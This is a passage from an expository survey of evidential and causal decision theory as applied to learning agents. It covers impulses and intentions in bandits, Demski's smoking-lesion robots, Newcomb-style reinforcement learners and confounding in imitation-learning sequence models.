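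The equality also holds without a coin toss if the decision to follow or override the impulse depends on nothing hidden that affects the payout. Suppose instead that sober gamblers override their impulse 80% of the time and drunk gamblers 20% of the time. Among gamblers with an impulse to play M1, those who switch to M2 would win 48% of the time and those who stay would win 18%. The interventional values are still 0.45 and 0.15. They differ from the observed rates because the final choice is again a sign of drunkenness, even given the impulse.

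Positivity can fail as well. The casino's ordinary customers always follow their impulse, so records of their play contain no switches to learn from.

In the casino, the impulse changes which act is best, so it is useful even to someone who already goes by interventional values. The tickle in the tickle defence makes the act uninformative about the lesion but leaves the ranking of the acts unchanged. The same is true of the intention when the new criterion is applied to the original smoking example. People who are about to smoke have a cancer risk of 0.275 whatever they do, so smoking is worth −1.75 to them and abstaining −2.75. For people who are about to abstain, smoking is worth 0.24 and abstaining −0.76. Smoking is better by 1 in both groups, so the intention makes no difference to the advice.

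Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, gives a graphical test for when recording an intention has no value. One adds the executed action to the graph as a separate variable and checks whether the intention is then d-separated from the reward. If it is, recording the intention has no value. An intention that is not d-separated from the reward can also lack value, as in the smoking example, where the intention predicts cancer but has no value for the decision.

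In the tutorial slides *Towards Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim (2020) labels following the impulse "EDT" (evidential decision theory), randomising "CDT" (causal decision theory), and randomising within an impulse "RDT". But the casino doesn't require a third theory. An evidentialist and a causal theorist who noticed their impulse would both take it into account, and both would switch machines if no other hidden factor affected their final choice.

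### Sequences of decisions

The monograph extends the criterion to decisions made one after another, using the shop whose records omit human errors. When the shelves are empty, the manager plans to place an order 90% of the time. Not ordering earns 0.9 on average if the manager had planned to order, but 0.1 if not. A rule that never orders when the shelves are empty earns the weighted average of these, the 0.82 given earlier, while a rule that always does the opposite of what the manager planned earns 0.9.

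Bareinboim and colleagues find the best rule by combining the state and the intention into one larger state and applying standard planning methods. This works because they assume, as Bruns-Smith and Zhou do, that each step has its own hidden influences. In simulations with ten decisions per episode, the total losses of a learner that ignored intentions grew at a constant rate over 5,000 episodes, while those of a learner that recorded them levelled off.

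Overriding one action can also change later intentions. Skalnes imagines a computer in a car that senses what the driver is about to do and can override it. If the computer reverses the turn signal, the driver may then intend to steer differently. One can still estimate how well a particular way of overriding the driver works, because this requires only the intentions that arise under it. But some drivers, left alone, would have signalled left and then turned left. It is harder to say what would have happened to them if the computer had reversed both actions, because once it reverses the signal, it cannot observe how they would otherwise have intended to steer. Skalnes leaves open whether one can determine this from the data.

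A system that uses human intentions needs a human present. The monograph therefore considers limiting how often the system may request input. A car, for example, might request the driver's input no more than 10% of the time. In the shop simulation, a limit of 10% gave only a small improvement over ignoring the manager, and a limit of 90% came close to the best possible result. If the intention has no value, the system can be fully autonomous without performing worse.

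### Whether artificial agents have impulses

The simulations supply the player with an impulse, so they don't test whether an agent can detect its own. The reply to the referees argued that this ability "is not a strong assumption in many settings", because one can interrupt any reasoning agent just before it acts and treat the choice it was about to make as its intention.

That choice isn't always informative. An ordinary bandit program picks an arm using its past rewards and a random number generator. Recording its choice before executing it would add nothing about the payouts beyond what the program's records already contain. The method can help only if something unrecorded influences both the choice and the reward. This is plausible when a program supervises a person, as in the car, or when one part of a system proposes actions using sensor readings that the part making the final decision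 doesn't receive. A single program with no such division may have no intention distinct from its action.

An agent may change its mind several times before acting. According to the monograph, only the last choice before the interruption counts as the intention. This causes a problem for gamblers who have learned to play against their impulses. Such a gambler might feel an impulse to play M1 but decide on M2. If M2 counts as their intention, applying the criterion to the old table leads them back to M1, which is the wrong machine. The table describes gamblers who acted on their first impulse, so it applies only to intentions formed in the same way. An agent that expects to be overridden might also form different intentions from the start, and would then need new data.

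### When nobody can overrule the choice

In medicine, both learning and using the criterion can require overruling a patient's or doctor's decision. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, object that this is often impossible or unethical, so the necessary data may not exist. Where there are only two treatments, an ordinary trial combined with records of routine practice can supply the missing values, as in the casino. But if a hospital learns from these values that some doctors' choices are mistaken, it still has to persuade those doctors to choose differently.

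Della Penna and colleagues study programs that can only recommend a treatment and then see which one the patient takes. In one of their examples, rich patients are healthier and always take a treatment, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. The treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Suppose wellbeing without treatment is 1 for the rich and 0 for the poor, half the patients are rich, and the program recommends the treatment at random half the time.

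| How the program groups patients | Average with treatment | Average without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| By what it recommended | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| By what the patient took | 0.42 | 0 |

Grouping patients by what they took makes a harmful treatment look very beneficial, because all the rich patients are in the treated group. Grouping them by recommendation gives the correct ranking but shows only half the harm, because the rich ignore the advice. Grouping by recommendation does measure the effect of recommending the treatment, which is the only thing the program controls.

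Records of what patients took can still speed up learning in other cases, such as when patients who benefit from a treatment are more likely to take it. Della Penna and colleagues therefore designed algorithms that learn from both groupings and determine which is more useful. In simulations based on the International Stroke Trial, their two algorithms saved 8.9 and 9.2 more lives than assigning treatments at random, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored compliance. Compliance is a weaker clue than a recorded intention because it is known only after the program makes its recommendation, and a patient who takes the recommended treatment might have taken it anyway.

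## Programmed agents that cannot see their preferences or are predicted (from 2015)

The smoking lesion example assumes that an agent deciding whether to smoke resembles the people in the table. For a computer program, this assumption can fail completely. If a thousand copies of one program receive the same inputs, they all choose the same act, whether or not they have the lesion. Evidentialists with the same information would all abstain, so the frequencies in the table can't come from a population of them. Anyone who smoked would have to be following another rule or using other information. This is the reference-class objection, that the statistics describe a class of decision-makers to which the agent doesn't belong.

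If every program abstained, smoking would have no conditional value. Suppose that a random device makes one program in ten smoke regardless of its calculations. Of 1,000 programs, 100 smoke, 20 of them with the lesion, and 14 of the 100 get cancer. Of the 900 that abstain, 126 get cancer. The rate is 14% in both groups, so a program that uses the records of programs like itself finds that smoking is no evidence of cancer, and it smokes. The evidential advice to abstain depended on a correlation that disappears when everyone follows the advice.

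The forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* presents the objection as a dilemma. If the lesion doesn't affect people's reasoning, then smoking as a result of reasoning isn't correlated with cancer, and an evidentialist should smoke. If the lesion does affect reasoning, the problem is ill defined, because the agent may be unable to carry out some strategies, or may succeed only with some probability. The second half of this argument doesn't always hold. In the earlier example of a lesion that nudges the hand towards the packet, the decision still makes a difference, and the two theories disagree about which decision to make.

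### Comparing whole decision theories

Sjölander formalizes the objection by adding two variables to the smoking graph, the decision theory an agent follows and the agent's own model of the population. These variables completely determine the act of anyone who follows evidential or causal decision theory, so a lesion that influences neither can't affect what they do.

To compare theories, Sjölander asks what a policy-maker would want to know: how well would people do, on average, if everyone were made to follow a given theory? The comparison includes a new theory, personal decision theory, which tells agents to maximise the utility that they themselves would get from an act, not the population average. It rests on two assumptions:

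- Each agent's model is correct about the quantities that its theory uses.
- The theory an agent follows affects its utility only through the act it chooses.

The first assumption implies that all evidentialists choose the same act as one another, and all causal theorists do too, because the population averages are the same for everyone. With both assumptions, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including evidential decision theory. This is because the average result when everyone does a is E[R | do(A=a)], and causal decision theory picks the act that maximizes it. In the original smoking example, the average result is −0.4 for causal decision theory and −1.4 for evidential decision theory.

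Personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory, because it picks the best act for each person separately. Suppose 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% abstaining, and each person gets 1 for the act that suits them and 0 for the other. Under causal decision theory everyone smokes, for an average of 0.6, while under personal decision theory everyone gets 1. But the first assumption then requires people to know exactly how each act would turn out for them, which is far more than anyone in the smoking example knows.

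The result about evidential decision theory is also limited, because the evidentialists in this comparison use averages from the existing, mixed population and ignore what they know about their own theory and model. An evidentialist who also conditioned on those two facts, and who still had some chance of doing either act, would find that smoking carried no information about the lesion, and so would smoke. The theorem therefore doesn't count against evidentialists who accept the reference-class objection.

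Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because an agent's theory may affect the prediction as well as the act. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if everyone switched from evidential to causal decision theory. Sjölander shows that causal decision theory does better on average when Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, the switch doesn't affect its prediction, so Δ is 0 and causal theorists get $1,000 more on average. If it also uses eye movements or brain activity that depend on the theory, Δ might be 0.8, and evidentialists would get $799,000 more on average. This comparison uses interventional values, but the intervention sets the agent's theory instead of its act.

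### Robots that cannot read their own preferences

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a 2017 forum essay, Abram Demski accepted that the usual lesion problem is ill posed and tried to repair it. This required a hidden cause that influences the acts of agents who all follow the same theory, and Demski used the agents' preferences for this.

The agents are robots with two parts. One part predicts what will happen and has no access to the robot's utility function, the numbers that represent its preferences. The other part combines these predictions with the utility function to choose an act. The predicting part has no access to this calculation either, so the robot can't use its preferences as evidence, which rules out the tickle defence.

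Half of the robots like smoking and value it at +10. The other half value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100.

| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, survives | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover's utilities | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
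| Other robot's utilities | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

A smoke-lover that follows causal decision theory gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list whether or not it smokes. Smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50, so it smokes. This is the right choice, because smoking doesn't affect what the hunter does.

Only some evidentialist smoke-lovers smoke, at a rate where smoking and abstaining have equal value. If they all smoked and the other agents didn't, smoking would be a sure sign of being on the list, so it would be worth −90 and abstaining would be worth 0. If they all abstained and the only smokers were robots acting at random, smoking would be no evidence, and its value would be −40 again.

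If random exploration makes each ordinary robot smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers end up smoking about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, about 60% of smokers are on the list, so smoking is worth about −50. Abstaining is worth about the same, because nearly all robots abstain and half of them are on the list. The smoke-lovers almost always give up the 10 points from smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway. A reader of the essay calculated the rates for other proportions of smoke-lovers and confirmed them by simulation.

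Demski admitted that this is a bad way to design an agent, but thought it a plausible extrapolation of the AI systems of the time and a reasonable model of people's ignorance of their own values. The design is also a clear case of a hidden direct cause, because the part of the robot that predicts outcomes has no access to the utility function, which influences the act and is linked to the hunter's list.

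### Treutlein's reply

Johannes Treutlein replied that the same kind of ignorance can make causal decision theory fail. In this version, robots don't care whether they live or die. A smoke-lover enjoys smoking, but smoking makes it terribly ill later unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that will survive. For the other robots, smoking is always worth −100. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

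Because ordinary robots never have a reason to smoke, a smoke-lover that follows evidential decision theory can infer from its own smoking that it is on the list, which makes smoking worth 10. A smoke-lover that follows causal decision theory keeps the probability that it is on the list at 50%, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. Since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, the one that abstains misses a guaranteed gain of 10.

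The table shows a smoke-lover's calculations in both games. The evidential values assume that smoke-lovers smoke and other robots don't.

| | Demski's game: smoke | Demski's game: abstain | Treutlein's game: smoke | Treutlein's game: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −40 | −50 | −40 | 0 |
| Evidential | −90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Either theory, if the robot knows its type | −90 | −100 | 10 | 0 |

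Each theory gives the right answer in only one of the two games. A robot that knew its type and had some chance of doing either act would choose correctly in both games under either theory.

Another commenter defended the causal answer in Treutlein's game with a story about a magic sword. The sword helps good people do heroic things but makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives, and people don't know which kind they are. Someone who believes that most people are evil seems right to leave the sword alone. They might infer that they are good from a warm feeling at the thought of heroic deeds, but that would be introspection, which the problem excludes. The story is a fair defence of the causal robot's choice given what it believes before acting. But the evidentialist robot doesn't introspect either, and instead gets the same information by asking what sort of robot would make the choice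 it is considering.

Treutlein traced the problem to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover considers that it might be an ordinary robot, but evaluates that case with a smoke-lover's utilities. It could instead use each type's own utilities. In Demski's game, both types would then value smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining at −50. Everyone would smoke, so smoking would reveal nothing about a robot's type. This removes the disagreement between the theories, but the robots no longer act on their own preferences at all, and ordinary robots smoke even though they don't want to.

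### Evidence without influence

Demski came to accept that causal decision theory can discard useful evidence, and gave a more everyday example. A football fan can't remember which team they support, but knows that when they buy team merchandise on impulse, they almost always pick the right team. They would love a mug with their own team's badge and hate one with any other.

Suppose there are four mugs, the right one is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, and the fan's impulse purchases are right 90% of the time. The conditional value of buying a given mug is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If something outside the fan's usual motives picked the mug, it would be right only a quarter of the time, so the interventional value is −5. An evidentialist therefore buys a mug, while a causal theorist doesn't. As with the casino gamblers, the two would agree if the fan noticed the impulse before acting, since buying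 the mug they felt drawn to would be worth 8 under both theories.

To explain how a fan who follows a decision theory could still be biased towards the right mug, Demski uses a program that calculates the usual values and then adds a tiny bonus for the favourite team. All four mugs have the same calculated value, so the bonus determines which one the program chooses. The choice therefore depends on a fact that the program's predictions leave out, even though the program otherwise follows the theory.

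Demski claims that the two theories differ only when the agent fails to observe some direct cause of its decision. This follows from the result that observing every direct cause makes the conditional and interventional values equal, provided every act has some chance of occurring. The claim doesn't settle how an agent should handle causes it can't observe. Demski had earlier suggested that causal decision theory compensates for them by removing correlations that would vanish if the agent could see everything behind its choice. The mug example shows that this can remove too much, because it discards what the choice reveals about the agent along with the mistaken idea that the choice controls it.

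Some unobserved causes are unavoidable, such as a cosmic ray that strikes a computer and changes the result of a calculation. A program that finds it is about to do something bizarre should suspect a malfunction, but causal decision theory may prevent it from drawing that conclusion. Demski thought building the machine with redundant memory and repeated calculations was better protection.

Demski's proposed rule keeps the evidence and compares only the effects. An agent may choose a* if

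E[R | do(A=a*), chose a*] ≥ E[R | do(A=a), chose a*] for every act a

Demski soon recognised this as ratifiability in Skyrms's sense. An act that passes the test is a fixed point, meaning the calculation leads back to it.

In Demski's game, the rule gives the right answer. Smoking is worth 10 more to a smoke-lover than abstaining, whatever its chance of being destroyed, so smoking is the only fixed point for smoke-lovers. In the other examples, the rule allows too many choices. The fan may buy any of the mugs or none of them. In Treutlein's game, a smoke-lover that supposes it will smoke knows that it is on the list and prefers to smoke. If all smoke-lovers abstain, a smoke-lover learns nothing by supposing that it will abstain, and smoking still looks too risky at −40.

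Choosing the fixed point with the highest expected value repeats the evidentialist's mistake. Suppose that smoke-lovers in Treutlein's game also hate being smoke-lovers, which lowers their utility by 1,000. If they smoke, they know they are smoke-lovers and expect −990. If they abstain, they think there is an even chance that they are ordinary robots and expect −500. They would abstain to avoid the bad news, though abstaining doesn't change what they are. Demski found no satisfactory rule for choosing between fixed points. Some problems, such as matching pennies against an opponent who predicts well, have no fixed point unless the agent may randomise.

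### Agents that act repeatedly

Robots usually make many decisions, and each one may reveal something about the causes of the next. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) defined three ways of planning for an agent whose environment contains hidden information about the agent. Let h be the record so far, including the agent's past actions; s the hidden state; e the next observation; a the next action; and π the agent's policy from now on. The three planners predict the next observation as follows.

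| Planner | Probability of the next observation |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Σₛ P(s given h, a) × P(e given s, h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | Σₛ P(s given h, π) × P(e given s, h, π) |
| Causal | Σₛ P(s given h) × P(e given s, h, a) |

The action-evidential planner treats its next action as evidence about the hidden state, while the policy-evidential planner also treats the actions it would take later as evidence. The causal planner has only one version, because intervening on future actions provides no evidence about what happens now.

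Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. They use it in place of the smoking lesion because smoking really does cause cancer. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. The causal and action-evidential planners both see the doctor, but only the causal planner would pet the kitten. The policy-evidential planner doesn't see the doctor, because it knows before any kitten appears that it wouldn't pet one, and takes this as a sign that it is healthy.

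Everitt and colleagues require such a planner to stick to its plan. This rules out most policies that try to control the weather in the same way, where the agent resolves to do something very unlikely if it rains and then concludes that rain is unlikely. If it did rain, the unlikely action would usually no longer be best, so the agent can't count on taking it.

The causal planner can also commit itself in advance. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may pay $300,000 for a contract that will cost it a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An evidential planner doesn't sign, because it intends to take one box anyway. The causal planner signs if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction. Taking both boxes would then leave it $1,000 worse off than taking one, so it will take one box, and a reliable predictor will foresee this. By signing, the causal planner expects to get about $700,000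 instead of $1,000.

All three planners treat their past actions as evidence, so the reference-class objection applies to them too. With the frequencies from the original smoking example, a causal planner that smoked yesterday would raise its probability of having the lesion from 0.2 to 0.5, even if its theory would have made it smoke with or without the lesion. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a fixed policy but give the agent a model in which every action has some chance of occurring. They set this conflict aside to study planning with a model that is accurate in the relevant respects.

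If there is only one possible hidden state, the action-evidential and causal planners make identical predictions, because the next action can't provide evidence about a state that is already certain. This is the sequential counterpart of full observability. The policy-evidential planner may still make different predictions, since its future actions can be evidence about chance events that haven't happened yet.

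The causal planner's choices depend on which uncertainties the designer puts into the hidden state. The designer can replace a model with several hidden states with a model that has only one, without changing the probability of any observable sequence. The evidential planners behave as before, but the causal planner now agrees with the action-evidential one. The designer could not tell from any record of actions and observations which model is right.

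### Predicting a policy or a random draw

Demski argued that an evidentialist program that knows its own policy and is uncertain only about its random draws will usually act like a causal theorist, except when someone can predict the draws.

A program in Newcomb's problem takes one box half the time, using a random number to decide. In one case, the predictor can see this policy but not the number, and it fills the opaque box if its own fair coin lands heads. In the other, it sees the number and fills the box exactly when the program will take one box.

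| What the predictor sees | Conditional value: one box | Conditional value: both boxes | Interventional value: one box | Interventional value: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The random number | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

When the predictor sees only the policy, the box is full half the time whichever act the program takes, so the conditional and interventional values agree. When the predictor sees the number, the conditional values change completely, but the interventional values stay the same because an outside intervention would override the number after the predictor had used it.

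Randomising makes the two values equal in a drug trial, but not against a predictor that can see the random number or reproduce it from the program's code and the starting value of its random number generator. The random number is then an unobserved cause of both the act and the payoff, so it is a confounder.

Equal values don't guarantee a good result, however. If a program takes one box with probability p and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, the program's average winnings are

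p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns $1,000,000. Yet at every p, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The values of the acts are calculated with the policy held fixed, so they leave out how the predictor would respond to a change in policy.

### What learning programs do

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in environments that respond to their policies. Its main example is a self-driving car. In a trial where the car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are, and careful driving may look best. If the company then makes every car drive carefully, other drivers may learn this and cut in front of them, a response the trial couldn't reveal.

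The learners in the study estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable. Otherwise, some other action would be better under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would switch.

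In one version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, but under any fixed policy, taking both is worth 5 more than taking one. Always taking both is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and the only one a learner that keeps exploring can settle on. A learner that stops exploring might keep taking one box because it no longer tests the alternative.

Every environment of this kind has a ratifiable policy if the environment responds smoothly to changes in the learner's policy, but learners don't always reach one. Bell and colleagues give a version of Death in Damascus in which the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to stay or flee with equal probability. A learner that takes its top-rated action except when it occasionally explores can't settle on that policy. Learners that choose in proportion to how good each action looks reached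 the best mixture in a similar problem if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where losing costs ten times what winning earns, simulated learners of both types kept cycling between the three moves.

The same learners behave differently if the predictor foresees the act itself. They then receive, on average, nearly $1,000,000 for taking one box and little more than $1,000 for taking both, so they learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues note that this version can be modelled as an ordinary learning problem. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen had earlier tested unmodified learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They found that the algorithms reached the solution that maximises expected utility, which in Nozick's presentation is to take one box.

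An ordinary learner therefore isn't committed to either decision theory. It averages the rewards that followed each of its actions, which gives conditional values. These match the interventional values only if nothing else that affects the reward can foresee the learner's random choices. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor of policies more realistic for AI, since programs can choose almost randomly even when others know their code.

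A program can avoid the bad result in Newcomb's problem by assigning values to whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such a program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents that can't put a probability on every possibility. It keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

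In the Newcomb test, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. A predictor with accuracy α reads the program's probability p of taking one box, then predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising p from 0 to 1 adds an average of $10 × (2α − 1) from the opaque box but loses the $1, so taking one box is best when α is above 0.55. When α is 0.9, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The program chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

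Worst-case reasoning had little to do with this result. Aryal and colleagues gave the program all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no unfavourable hypothesis to guard against. Any planner that compared whole policies by their expected winnings would have made the same choices. An evidentialist that evaluated single acts, knew p and could not foresee its own draw would have preferred taking both boxes at any p between 0 and 1.

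Worst-case reasoning mattered more in a test with two slot machines, where the better-paying machine sometimes carried a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of runs had this trap, an ordinary Bayesian learner that assigned traps a low probability had a median loss of about 610 compared with the best policy, while the infra-Bayesian program and a Bayesian learner with the right probability each lost about 10. When only 1% of runs had the trap, the infra-Bayesian program lost about 40 because of its caution, while the Bayesian learner with the right probability lost 0.4.

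## Sequence models trained on experts who know more (from 2019)

Unlike a program that learns from its own rewards, a sequence model usually starts from a record of someone else's choices. It reads a series of symbols, such as the words of a text or the moves and results of a game, and predicts the next one. If the series records an expert at work, the model can also act. It predicts what the expert would do next, does it, adds the action and its result to the record, and predicts again. Language models write text this way, one word or piece of a word at a time.

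Behavioural cloning trains a model to copy an expert's recorded actions. It can fail when the expert knew something that isn't in the record.

### Two doors

A prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. An expert knows which door it is behind and always opens that one. A sequence model is trained on records of which door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not of what the expert knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this example with boxes.

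The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing where the prize is. It gives each door a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens door 1, it is certain that the prize is there. Now suppose the model has to choose, and opens door 1 at random. Let θ be the door with the prize. If the model treats its own action as the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | A=1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

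If it treats the action as an intervention, the choice says nothing about the prize:

P(θ=1 | do(A=1)) = P(θ=1) = 1/2

The second answer is correct. If the prize is worth 1, each door has a conditional value of 1 in the expert's records and an interventional value of 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a delusion. More records of the expert wouldn't correct it, because the records are accurate and the error comes from applying them to a different chooser. In a log of the model's own random choices, the model would find the prize half the time, and the two values would agree. The model could not carry out the expert's policy itself, which Schulte and Poupart treat as a warning sign that conditional values may mislead.

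### How a guess becomes a habit

When a task has many steps, the model updates its probabilities after each action a and result o. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". They differ only in P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have done a. An agent that chose a without knowing θ has to leave this term out and learn only from the action's effects.

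Ortega and colleagues compared the two rules on a five-armed bandit. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 1 first and wins nothing. If the model correctly treats its pull as an intervention, the probability that arm 1 is best falls from 0.20 to 0.08. If the model treats the pull as an observation of the expert's action, that probability rises to 0.33. It rises with each losing pull because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 1 if it is the best arm, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't.

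Each version ran three times, for 20 pulls per run. When the model treated past actions as the expert's, it found the best arm in one run, pulled the same wrong arm 19 times in another, and pulled a wrong arm 14 times in the third. When it treated past actions as interventions, it tried more arms at first and chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten pulls of every run.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested many versions of the same bandit for 2,000 pulls each. In some versions, the cloned policy picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, so it was right one time in five. In others it matched the expert, and a small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could switch the result. With the expert described above, the payouts reliably overcome a false belief only if the best arm pays more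 than about 86% of the time and the others less than about 14%. The policy that did not treat its own past actions as evidence matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

A longer record therefore helps only if the observations in it correct the model faster than the actions mislead it. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) expect the error to be small when most of the evidence comes from how the environment responds, and large when most of it comes from the expert's choices. Their example is a self-driving car trained on drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they can't see. The car doesn't receive the forecast, and might treat its own speed as evidence that there is no ice.

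### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, which they call counterfactual teaching, requires an expert who is available during training. The model chooses an action, which goes into the record. The expert, who knows θ, then says what they would have done at that point. Training raises the probability the model gives to the expert's answer, but the answer never enters the record.

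To see why this works, consider the joint probability of θ and a training history:

P(θ) × Π P(aₜ | earlier history) × P(oₜ | θ, earlier history, aₜ)

The action terms don't contain θ, because the model chose its actions without seeing θ. They therefore cancel in the probability of θ given the history, which leaves the interventional update. So a model that predicts the expert's answers as well as possible must weight what the expert would do under each θ by the correct probability of that θ. The training satisfies sequential ignorability, since the model's action depends only on the recorded history and a random draw.

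The method resembles DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. Swamy and colleagues tried DAgger on simulated robots that had to run at a speed only the expert knew. A cloned policy performed worse when it was given the last five steps of history, but DAgger's performance did not drop sharply with the same history.

Counterfactual teaching doesn't work if only old recordings of the expert are available. Once the model does something different from the expert, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Another recording may begin with the model's action, but θ may have been different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open. Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings can be enough under strong assumptions: there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, θ stays fixed within each, and every action recurs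 in every state. One can then learn how the environment behaves in each recording and, ignoring the actions, look for the recordings that match the present environment. Their practical method instead lets the imitator explore the environment and learn how θ affects it.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, retrained a model on its own attempts, without an expert in the second stage. Their test is a padlock with 15 switches. Ten have a correct setting that never changes, while the correct setting for the last five is random and known only to the experts. A small model trained on the experts' play learned that the lock opens once the experts have set the last five switches, and it predicted the same for its own guesses. Retraining on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, cut the gap between its predictions and the truth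 from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure. The model still opened the lock about as often (17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% before), because retraining corrected its predictions without revealing the code.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about the agent's own later behaviour. A player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among random players, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time. A model trained on these players to imitate the winners therefore starts with a heart two times in three, even though it would always win after starting with a diamond, because it would then pick two more. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining the model on its own wins leads to an optimal policy, provided that every action has a nonzero probability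 at the start.

A model that updates correctly may still not look for information it lacks. Suppose a switch beside the two doors shows where the prize is, and pressing it carries no penalty. The expert never needs the switch, so a model that copies the expert never presses it, even if it correctly treats the prize's location as unknown. Vuorio and colleagues similarly warn that the interventional policy may not discover the hidden fact as quickly as a policy that explores deliberately.

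### Where plain conditioning works

Ortega and colleagues list settings in which a model can safely condition on its own actions. The table adds two more and gives the condition each satisfies.

| What the model learns from | Condition satisfied | Do the two values agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Records that include the prize's location | Full observability and action sufficiency | Yes |
| Records whose observations all but reveal the hidden fact | Action sufficiency, approximately | Nearly |
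| Records of an expert who ignores the hidden fact | Sequential ignorability | Yes |
| Records of the model's own choices | Sequential ignorability | Yes |
| Records of an expert who uses the hidden fact | None | Not in general |

The third row follows *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026), which shows that an imitator's conditional and interventional targets generally differ but coincide if the expert's rule doesn't vary with the hidden variable. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly show that, for sequences of decisions, cloning achieves the expert's performance if the learner sees the inputs to the expert's policy and no hidden confounder remains.

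An analyst who knew the expert's choice probabilities could use them to reweight the records in the bandit example. This would not work in the door example, because the expert never opens the wrong door, so the records violate positivity.

### The brake light

An imitator can also fail when nothing is hidden. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from camera recordings showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well from one moment to the next, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. A model that can't see the dashboard learns to respond to the pedestrian and drives well.

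The light is an effect of braking, and the camera shows everything the driver responded to, so action sufficiency holds. Given the whole image, braking has the same value whether one observes it or sets it. The policy fails because it relies on the wrong part of the image. Recordings in which the light was on but the driver had no reason to keep braking would teach the model to ignore the light, but more recordings would not help the model in the two-door example.

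The two failures are easy to confuse because both can make an imitator repeat itself, and both can make it perform worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern after adding the previous action to the screen in the video game Pong. To solve this, they train one network to act on any subset of the variables, then find the right subset by trying the policies out or asking an expert.

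Whether the braking example involves hidden confounding depends on what the camera shows. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as an unobserved cause of both the braking and the light, which makes it a hidden confounder.

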